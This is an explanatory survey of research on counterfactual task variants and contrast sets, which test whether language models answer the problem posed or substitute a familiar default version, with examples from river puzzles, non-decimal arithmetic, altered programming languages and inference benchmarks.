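# Counterfactual task variants: testing whether language models solve the problem posed or a familiar one

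## What does it mean to solve a familiar problem instead of the one posed?

A counterfactual task variant is a well-known task with one condition changed so that the usual answer, or the usual way of reaching it, is now wrong. Researchers use these variants to test whether a language model solves the problem it was given or falls back on the familiar version. The original task can't test this, because a model that has seen the solution can score as well as one that works it out.

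In an old puzzle, a man has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If the man leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. *Thinking Inside and Outside the Box* (2016) notes that the puzzle appears in eighth-century writings. The trick is to bring the goat back on one trip, and the shortest solution takes seven crossings.

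In June 2024 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France, asked ChatGPT for the smallest number of crossings a farmer needs to get across a river with two chickens, using a boat that has room for one person and two animals. The correct answer is one. ChatGPT answered five, according to the post by Gowers that FavTutor reproduced, and another user got the answer three from Claude 3.5. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a case in which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, gave a plan with nine crossings even though the user had told it that the farmer did not need to cross at all.

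None of these numbers is seven, so the models were not just repeating the old solution. Three would be correct if the boat carried one animal at a time, as in the old puzzle but not the new one. The models seem to have carried over some of the old puzzle's conditions, or at least its repeated crossings. Reports of correct answers to slightly reworded versions also suggest this. One user found that Claude solved the problem once "animals" replaced "chickens". DailyAI reported a correct answer to a version that left out the word "trips", and noted that Meta's chatbot had called a similar question a "classic puzzle". These wordings differ in how closely they resemble the famous text, but the logic is the same. Still, these are single exchanges that people posted because they were funny, and a newer GPT-4o answered correctly in FavTutor's own trial.

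The example is now out of date. In May 2026, Gowers described in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* how a model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help. But the underlying error persisted after the models of 2024. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) removed the trick from well-known riddles and found the error in nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, when they were run without extended reasoning.

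### Training text, prompts and reasoning models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, in which some problems appear much more often than others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking at once, describes the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle as one of the most heavily represented reasoning problems in training data. A version with two chickens and a roomy boat must be rare by comparison. When a new question begins like the famous puzzle, much of what the model has learned favours the famous continuation, and a few differing words have to outweigh it. Those words may be easy to miss, or they may change the problem a good deal. The version in *GIM* adds weight limits and a dove that provides lift, which makes three crossings enough.

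Researchers give a model a task by prompting it, which means writing the task out as text for the model to continue or answer. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so researchers have to put any information about a changed condition in the prompt or an accompanying image. The phrasing can matter a lot, and they often add a sentence asking the model to think step by step.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking among the early examples. Some models can run with or without the chain, so a result for one setting may not hold for the other.

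### Default versions and variants

The *default version* of a task is the form that appears most often in training text. A *variant* is the same task with a condition changed so that the correct answer, or the procedure that gives it, is different. The *default answer* is correct for the default version and wrong for the variant. *Substitution* is answering the default version when the prompt contains the variant. Researchers don't observe substitution directly but infer it from what the model writes.

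Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, supply a compact notation. They treat a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

which takes an input $x$ to an output $y$ under a set of conditions $w$. In addition, $f$ is the adding, $x$ is the pair of numbers and $w$ includes the number base. The conditions that hold for most instances of the task in text are the default world, $w^{\text{default}}$. For arithmetic that means base ten, where 27 + 15 = 42. In base nine the same digits add up to 43, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over.

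A variant can keep the input $x$ and change $w$, as with arithmetic in other bases, or keep $w$ and edit $x$ so that $f_w(x)$ changes, as in contrast sets, which are groups of test items made by small edits to one original. The distinction depends on what one counts as a condition. The chicken puzzle does both, since it changes the passengers and the capacity of the boat.

What the researcher can observe is the model's own version of the function. Wu and colleagues write it as

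$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

or, in words, the answer $y'$ to which the model gives the highest probability after reading a description of the task and input and a description of the conditions. The test compares $h$ with the true $f_w(x)$, once under the default conditions and once under the changed ones. Substitution is the case in which $h(f, w, x)$ behaves as if the second description were not there.

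A variant's conditions only need to be less common than the default. Base-nine addition appears in textbooks, and Wu and colleagues say they do not aim for conditions that never occur in training data. A variant is useful when it closely resembles the original in everything but the answer. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning (2024)* sets out rules of this kind for logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The altered puzzle should look much like the original, be solvable by the same principle at roughly the same difficulty, and have exactly one solution, different from the old one.

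### Two hypotheses and what they predict

A model that does well on the default version may have a general procedure for $f$ that takes the conditions into account, in which case it should do about as well on the variant. Or it may have a procedure, or a store of answers, that works only under $w^{\text{default}}$, in which case its score should fall when the conditions change. The *default-variant gap* measures this drop as accuracy on the default version minus accuracy on the variant.

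The prediction holds only if the model has understood the change and the variant is no harder than the default version. The second condition is much harder to ensure than the first. To test the first, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easy question whose answer depends on the changed condition. For base nine, they asked which whole number follows a given one. A model that answers this correctly but still fails at the sums has at least registered the base.

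The two hypotheses are also not mutually exclusive. Wu and colleagues found that models scored lower on the variants but mostly still beat chance, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. A model might add correctly in any base but do so more reliably in base ten. It might also have a sound general procedure and fail to use it when the question looks familiar. The chicken puzzle brings this last possibility to mind, but we can't identify it from the gap in scores.

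### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose two models both score 96 out of 100 on default versions and 60 out of 100 on the matching variants, a gap of 36 points. Of the first model's 40 errors on the variants, 36 are the default answer. The second model's errors are scattered over many values, and only two happen to be the default answer.

Outside the 36 cases in which it gave the default answer, the first model got 60 of 64 right, or 94%, which is close to its score on the default versions. It seems able to do the task, but about a third of the time it answered the default question instead of the one posed. Excluding default answers barely changes the second model's accuracy, since it got 60 of the remaining 98 right. Its errors could come from slips in calculation, a variant that is harder than the default, or a procedure only partly adapted to the new condition. Drawing more attention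 to the changed words might fix most of the first model's errors but very few of the second's.

The *share of errors that equal the default answer* puts a number on this. If a model makes $E$ errors on variants and $D$ of them are the default answer, the share is

$$s = \frac{D}{E}$$

which is 90% for the first model and 5% for the second. What counts as a high share depends on how many wrong answers are available. If a question has $k$ options, one of them the default answer, a model that errs at random will pick the default answer in $1/(k-1)$ of its errors. With four options that is a third. With two it is all of them, so on a yes-or-no question whose answer has flipped, the share is 100% for any model that makes a mistake, and it carries no information.

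Published figures also differ in what they divide by. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science programming problems, changed what some problems asked for, for example from a maximum to a minimum, and found that the model still gave the original answer in 36% of cases. That is a share of cases, right and wrong together. So is the "bias rate" that Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, report for models that read images. When the researchers altered familiar pictures, 75.70% of answers matched the familiar fact, and mean accuracy was 17.05%. To turn a rate $b$ over all answers into a share of errors, divide by the error rate:

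$$s = \frac{b}{1 - a}$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the variants. For Vo and colleagues this gives roughly 91%. Some of their questions allow only two answers, which pushes the figure up.

A low share of errors that match the original answer is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can carry over the old method without reaching the old answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited competition problems so that the original solution no longer worked. For 15 of the 18 models they tested, fewer than 10% of the errors on the edited problems equalled the original answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the 15, yet when the researchers read 20 error cases by hand, they attributed about 25% of its errors to memorization. The sample is small and the judgement is theirs, but one of their examples shows how the count can miss a case. The original problem asked for all integers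 that satisfy an equation, and the answer was 5. The edited problem changed the equation and asked for only the smallest integer, which is 10. OpenAI's o1-mini answered 10 and 13. It had solved the new equation but answered the old request for all integers, and the count misses this error because the reply does not equal 5.

Classifying the style of reasoning in a reply catches errors that a strict match would miss. Fascendini and colleagues did this with altered riddles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which follows from counting the days. The researchers coded whether each reply took the question at face value or looked for a trick, and 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles were in replies that looked for a trick. However,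 this method also counts replies that invent a new trick, which is different from recalling the old one.

A model can also give the default answer for other reasons. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed mathematics problems by hiding one of the given numbers, supplying the original answer as a known fact and asking for the hidden number. Depending on the problem set, between 0.2% and 5.7% of all replies repeated the original answer. The 5.7% comes from a cruder form of the test that often left the original question in the prompt next to the new one, so some of those replies may have answered the wrong question. Every reversed problem also contains the original answer, so a model can copy it whether or not it has memorized the problem. Copying does not explain one reply well, though. The model worked out the correct result, −1, but rejected this because a number of feet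 cannot be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct value of that expression is 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem.

### Causal what-if questions and adversarial examples

The word "counterfactual" has an older use in questions about causes, which ask what would have happened if some event had not. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 such questions, including what would have followed if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single right answer. One good reply might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet and another rival devices, so the researchers scored the causal links in each explanation and its coverage of points they had set in advance. A task variant, such as arithmetic in another base, has an answer that anyone can check, and the model doesn't have to explain why the world uses base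 ten or imagine history without it. Wu and colleagues do draw a loose connection between the two uses. They compare their method to what causal theorists call an intervention, since the experimenter sets the conditions $w$ by hand and leaves the rest alone.

Adversarial examples are more closely related to variants, and easier to confuse with them, because both start from a small edit. In the usual kind of adversarial example, an attacker's edit changes the model's answer although the right answer stays the same. In a variant, the edit changes the right answer, and the model fails by keeping its old one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied both failures in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and called the second kind invariance-based. They found that defences against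 the first kind made classifiers more prone to the second. A classifier that has learned to disregard small changes will also disregard some that matter. A language model that gives steady answers under rewording may therefore still miss that the boat has room for two.

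## What do small edits that change the correct answer reveal?

Until about 2020, a typical language model learned one task from one dataset. Researchers collected thousands of questions with answers, trained the model on most of them and tested it on the rest. Any habits of the people who wrote the questions appeared in both parts, so a model that picked up those habits could score well without learning the task. Contrast sets can reveal this because their small edits to the test questions change the correct answer but keep most of the wording, including whatever the model may be relying on.

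Linguists have long compared near-identical words, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that a language treats two sounds as different. In 2011 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd schema challenge, in which changing one word alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase.

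### Shortcuts in inference tests

In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether a premise guarantees that a hypothesis is true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers used templates to build a test called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, the shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer.

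Four models, including BERT, one of the best of the time, all did well on the ordinary test. On HANS, they were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but mostly less than 10% accurate where it failed. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy far below 50% can identify a shortcut in a way that errors alone can't, because a model that was guessing would be right about half the time.

McCoy and colleagues could also look for the source of the shortcut, because they had the training set. They counted 2,158 pairs that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could account for those pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

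Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited items for training as well as testing. A model trained on 500,000 original inference items scored 90.4% on original test items but 54.3% on items whose premises editors had revised. They then compared two much smaller training sets of equal size, one with only original items and one that mixed in revised ones. Training on the mixed set instead of the original-only set raised accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on original items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

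Training on such edits can teach a model to depend on a few features of a text and neglect others that may also bear on the answer, because editors who work by simple patterns change only those few. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this weakness mathematically.

### Contrast sets and consistency

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the editing of test items into a general method. They describe the problem as systematic gaps, meaning kinds of input that a dataset leaves out. In one large inference dataset, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, even though a hypothesis about a cat can follow from a premise. The test items have the same gap as the training items, so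 a model that predicts "does not follow" whenever the word "cat" appears loses very little accuracy on the test.

Filling every gap is impossible, so the researchers examined the surroundings of individual test items, which they call pivots. For a pivot $x$ and a measure of distance $d$, the *local decision boundary* is the set

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

which contains every input $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the pivot, together with its correct answer $y'$. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this set, usually one whose answers differ from the pivot's. The definition leaves open how to measure the distance between two sentences. In practice the researchers relied on experts to write an item that was similar but different in meaning.

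One of their pivots comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, face to face in one image. Each of four edits makes the sentence false. Three change its wording, replacing the dogs with cats, "two" with "three", or the similar colours with different ones. The fourth keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph.

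Suppose a model checks the animal but ignores number and colour. It gets the original and the cats right and the other two sentences wrong. Another model that always answers "false" gets all three edited sentences right and only the original wrong, so it scores 75% on the four sentences without looking at anything. *Contrast consistency* gives neither model any credit, because a set counts only if every answer in it is right. Over $N$ sets,

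$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y} = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x_i)\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to $x'$ and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In the scores that Gardner and colleagues report, each set includes its pivot.

Consistency is a strict measure even for a good model. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of four items right, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. If the errors all fall in the same sets instead, consistency rises to 90%, and if no set has more than one error, it drops to 60%. A consistency score therefore means little without the model's accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a measure that compares a model's consistency with what equally accurate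 models could achieve.

### What the 2020 tests found

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its original authors, wrote the edits by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes. The team then tested a model at or near the best of the time for each dataset, after training it on the original training items. These are four of the results, in per cent:

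| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? (parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The DROP accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

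The parsing result is the most informative about the kind of error. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If it is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded". There were 150 such pairs, and the percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edited sentences and 26 pairs with both correct. Independent errors would have given about 45 pairs with both correct. The parser got the edited sentence right only 27% of the time when it got the original right, but 81% of the time when it got the original wrong. A parser would produce this pattern if it decided from the words before the phrase and gave both sentences the same analysis. Gardner and colleagues give the same explanation. The film reviews cannot be compared in this way, because accuracies were so high that consistency had to lie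 between about 78% and 84%.

The DROP edits raise a different problem because some of them added a reasoning step, which made the question harder. But in a sample of 100 edited questions, the model scored highest on those with an added step, at 67.5. It scored 53.2 where the edit reversed the meaning, as in changing "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. Extra difficulty can't explain why the model did best on the questions with an added step. The researchers had modelled the added steps on common patterns in the training data, whereas changing the order of events removed a regularity, because questions about which event came first usually listed the events in the order of the passage.

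Team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets to check whether the edited items were harder in general. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. Their largest drop was from 95.2 to 88.4, on a dataset about what pronouns refer to, where the model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.4. They were experts testing their own team's work, so they are a favourable sample.

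Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only *negative predictive power*. A wrong answer shows that the model departs from the correct boundary near the pivot, but a perfect score shows only that it is right at the points someone chose to test. For example, none of the three edited sentences about the chow dogs changes which way the dogs are facing, so a model that ignored their direction could get all three right.

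### From one dataset to web text

General language models learn tasks from web text and other sources rather than from a single training set. Testers can't inspect those sources, so for most models they can no longer make the count that McCoy and colleagues made. The shortcut now comes from how often things appear together in the training text. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes the training corpora as vast and undisclosed, and raises the concern that test questions leak into them. Gardner's contrast sets have been public since 2020, so a current model may have seen both the original items and the edits.

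This also changes what counts as the default version. An original film review has an advantage over an edited one because of patterns in one dataset, not because the edited one is more obscure. With a general model, the tester has to guess which version the training text favours. That guess is fairly safe for a famous puzzle but much less safe for an ordinary question.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested newer models on the old DROP contrast set. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, scored 84.3 on the original items and 53.5% on consistency, about 4 and 14 points higher than the 2020 model. The gap between the two scores had narrowed but was still about 31 points.

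CondaQA, a dataset about negation, pairs each question with four versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could play the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar is also destroyed. People answered 91.9% of the original items correctly and got all four versions right for 81.6% of the questions. For o3-mini, the figures were 72.4% and 45.9%.

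Those scores come from chats that contained the related passages together. When Gill and colleagues used a separate chat for each passage, o3-mini's consistency fell to 40.3%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 48.5% to 36.2%. Putting the versions in one chat probably makes the difference easier to notice, so separate chats are the better test for substitution. If o3-mini were equally accurate on all four versions and its errors were independent, its consistency would be 26%, well below 40.3%. Its errors therefore seem to cluster in difficult questions, whereas the 2020 parser often got one sentence of a pair right because it got the other wrong.

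### Should models write the test items?

Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using models. They argued that writers who see a model's answers while editing drift towards that model's weaknesses, which makes the test unfair to it and too easy for other models. They also argued that a program can't reliably produce edits that change the answer unless it can already do the task. This second argument is much weaker now that models can do many of these tasks.

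Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edits for DROP and CondaQA. Researchers in the field often preferred these to the human-written ones, but they were mostly easier. On DROP, o3-mini answered both a question and its edited version correctly in 60% of human-written pairs and 76% of model-written ones. On CondaQA, Llama 3.3 had the highest consistency of five models on the human-written items and the lowest on the model-written items. The samples had only about 50 sets each, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results show that model-written items can be valid without being as difficult as human-written ones.

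### Contrast tests on the models of 2026

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, built on contrast sets to test 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took multiple-choice questions and added a short update that made a different option correct. For example, a rule against interfering with files is sensible until a malicious program starts encrypting the server and waiting causes harm. They measured how often each model kept its original answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly before the update. On average, models kept that answer 32.4% of the time on 351 safety dilemmas and 15.1% of the time on two sets of commonsense questions.

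| Model | Kept the old answer, safety (%) | Kept the old answer, commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 15.4 |

These rates are not shares of errors, but for some of the questions they can be converted using the published scores. On 125 dilemmas about dividing a scarce resource, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 64 errors after the update, and at least 59 of them (92%) were the old answer. Random errors would match the old answer only a third of the time, so the model was mostly keeping its earlier choice. Choi and Kwon attribute the higher rates on safety questions to training that rewards models for following safety rules, which is a different source of default answers from frequency in web text. The commonsense figures are closer to the older contrast sets, but they are less certain because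 a language model wrote the updates, and a human check of a sample found 94.3% of them valid. The roughly 6% that were invalid could account for much of Gemini's 8.4%, but not for Claude's 43.8%.

A test made only of edits that change the correct answer would reward a model for changing its answer every time. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) therefore also includes edits that add an irrelevant fact. Qwen3-4B, a small model, never changed a correct answer because of an irrelevant fact. But when an edit changed the correct answer to a problem the model had first solved correctly, it kept its old answer 60% of the time. Dhanda tested this model on only 20 short logic problems, and its first answer was in the same conversation, so it may have kept that answer because it had just written it.

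Testing models on edits that preserve the correct answer can't replace testing them on edits that change it, because a model can pass the first kind of test by ignoring the edit. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models through training on problems about what follows from a chain of statements, and compared both kinds of edit on the same 345 problems. Between an early and a late stage of training, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 96.8% when the edit preserved the answer, but fell from 62.6% to 20.9% when it changed the answer. With more training, these models behaved increasingly as if they were ignoring the edits.

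The correct answer to a contrast item can come from an experiment instead of an expert's judgement. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) asks language models to predict which of three neural network designs or training methods will work best on a given dataset. The researchers trained the candidates on pairs of similar datasets and kept the 52 pairs in which each dataset had a clear winner and the winners differed. The language models chose the familiar favourite at similar rates for both datasets in a pair, although it could be right for only one.

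## Do models keep a skill when the rules of the task change?

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that adds up to nine leaves 0 and carries 1 to the left. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is also nine, which does the same. The result is 100, which equals 81 in base ten.

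A model that replies 89 has given the default answer. Base nine has no digit 9, so the model almost certainly added in base ten. Other wrong answers have other causes. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a model that had to add 411 and 421200 in base five and answered 422211 instead of 422111. Decimal addition gives 421611, so the model had apparently worked in base five but got one digit wrong.

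The edits in a contrast set change the question itself, whereas here only the sentence that states the rules is different.

### Eleven tasks under changed rules

In 2023 Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, including addition, logic, drawing and guitar chords. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and, in most cases, Google's PaLM-2 on each task under both the default and the changed rules. They ran nearly all the tests both with and without asking the models to think step by step.

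For addition, they drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers for each base. In bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the decimal one, since a sum like 11 + 22 is 33 in both and can't show which base the model used.

For programming, they invented a language called ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that, like MATLAB and R, it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. One of their test programs adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. Given the list [4, 88], it prints 88 in Python, where position 1 is the second item, and 4 in ThonPy. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked the model whether a four-move opening was legal.

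GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models on these three tasks. Its scores with step-by-step prompting, in per cent, were:

| Task | Default version | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| Addition in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| Addition in base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| What does this program print? | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
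| Is this chess opening legal? | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 was better at writing programs than at predicting their output, but its accuracy dropped about as much from Python to ThonPy. On 53 problems where the numbering matters, its first attempt worked 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% on the chess variant doesn't show whether it was guessing or sometimes answering the default question instead. Half of the openings were legal only from the normal start and the other half only from the changed one, so a model that ignored the swap would be wrong on the variant whenever it judged the default version correctly. If GPT-4 had always ignored the swap, it would have scored about 12%. Its actual score is close to what guessing would give, but it would have got the same score by answering the default question for 45% of the openings and the real question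 for the rest, with its usual accuracy on both.

### Did the model understand the new rule?

To check whether models understood base nine, Wu and colleagues asked which number follows a given one. In base nine, 20 follows 18, but a model counting in base ten would answer 19. Half of the 200 questions were of this kind. The other half started from a number ending in 0, such as 20, which is followed by 21 in both bases. These questions detect a model that carries every time because it has learned only that the task is unusual.

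A model that counted in base ten throughout would get 50%. GPT-4 got 90%, so it had mostly recognized the base, and a failure to do so doesn't explain its 38.6% on the sums. Claude got 47.5% and PaLM-2 got 53.5%, about what decimal counting would give. With step-by-step prompting, both were right on fewer than 1% of the base-nine sums, but this is weak evidence of how well they can add in base nine, because they may not have been working in base nine at all.

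Passing a check on the new rules can also show little about whether a model can apply them. In one task, the researchers redefined the compass directions and asked for the coordinates of three objects in a room. When they rotated the directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 stated all four correctly in every reply but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of the rooms, compared with 98% under the usual directions and about 17% for random placement. GPT-4 could pass the check by copying the new directions from the prompt. Its below-chance score suggests that it then placed the objects using the usual directions.

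### Common variants, rare variants and worked examples

Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare outside exercises. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain this gap, because 9 and 11 are next to 10. Unfamiliar digits don't explain it either, since base 16 needs six letters as extra digits and base 11 needs only one. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do better under more common conditions, which looks like an effect of memory. They didn't count how often each base appears in training text, so the ranking by frequency is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

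The room task fits the same pattern. GPT-4 got 71% when only north and south were swapped, but no more than 24% under any other change. The vertical axis points up in some widely used plotting programs and down in others, so training text probably contains both conventions.

So a model can also memorize answers to a variant. In base 8, GPT-4's score fell from 82.3% to 60.2% when it had to think step by step. To explain similar drops elsewhere, the researchers suggest that a model may have memorized results without knowing how to derive them, so it makes more errors when it has to write out the derivation.

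Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 a great deal. It got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right with no examples, 48.1% with one, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. With sixteen examples it matched its decimal score in base 8, but it was still 11 to 13 points short in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off. A few examples can hardly teach a model to add, so they probably helped GPT-4 use a method it already had. If so, the score without examples understated its ability.

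Models that did better on the default versions also usually did better on the variants, and longer sums lowered scores on both. This pattern would not be expected from a model that had only stored decimal answers, which is part of why Wu and colleagues think that stored answers and a more general skill can coexist.

They also see the slow fall in decimal scores as a sign of memorization. Between two-digit and four-digit sums, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. They argue that remembered answers don't get harder as the numbers get longer. This is less convincing for the longer sums, because a model could conceivably store all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that used a well-practised procedure and seldom made errors would also lose accuracy slowly.

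### Other bases since 2023

This gap has closed on simple problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number problems in base ten and in other bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in both conditions.

A model can solve such problems in more than one way. It can carry in nines, as in the worked sum above, or it can convert 27 and 62 to decimal (25 and 56), add them to get 81, and convert the result back to base 9 to get 100. The second method uses the default skill, with a conversion before and after. It still counts as a success because it answers the question posed, but it doesn't show that the model has a general procedure for adding in any base.

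Wu and colleagues worried that models could use a similar workaround in their logic task, which replaced sensible premises with absurd ones. If "dogs" becomes "headphones", a model can change the word back, solve the familiar problem and translate the answer. They think this may be why scores on the altered problems were fairly high. GPT-4 scored 82.7%, compared with 98.8% on the originals.

Newer tests use harder material. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models add and multiply numbers of up to ten digits in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. Most of the gaps in this section were measured on single attempts, so they can miss a method that a model has but uses unreliably.

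*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) converts whole mathematics problems to base nine without stating the base, so 7 + 5 equals 13. A program then tries to solve the converted problems as if they were decimal and discards any for which this gives an acceptable answer. The scoring rejects replies that contain the digit 9, which base nine does not have. This is a fair way to measure accuracy, but it treats 89 the same as an unreadable reply, even though 89 is the error that reveals most about what the model did.

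Small models still lose much of their accuracy when the rules change, even after training meant to improve their reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When the problems stated rules that contradict known facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

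### Programming languages with altered rules

Whereas ThonPy changed one convention of a familiar language, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed most of the operators. The researchers gave 11 models the complete formal rules of a small C-like language and asked them to work out the final values of programs written in it.

In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracts, − adds, and < means "greater than". With those rules, 8 + 2 is 6. In another version, they replaced operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which very few texts contain. Only the swapped version has a default answer, because the unknown letters have no old meaning. If a model's only problem were following formal rules, the swap should hurt its performance no more than the new letters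 do.

For short programs, with a median of 19 lines, and one of two styles of writing the rules, these were some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |

All five are reasoning models. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% with symbols it had hardly ever seen, so it could evidently apply rules it had just been given. It failed with familiar symbols because of their old meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap.

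Wording mattered here too, as QwQ's score rose from 7% to 71% when the researchers wrote the swapped rules in the other style, which describes execution in larger steps. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.3's score from 25% to 77% under the usual meanings but didn't help under the swapped ones, where the score went from 5% to 2%.

As a comprehension check, the models had to match each formal rule with one of five plain-language descriptions. Most models scored close to perfect, including on the altered rules. This eliminates the simplest explanation for their errors in applying the rules, which is that they couldn't read the notation, though recognizing one rule is much easier than applying dozens in order.

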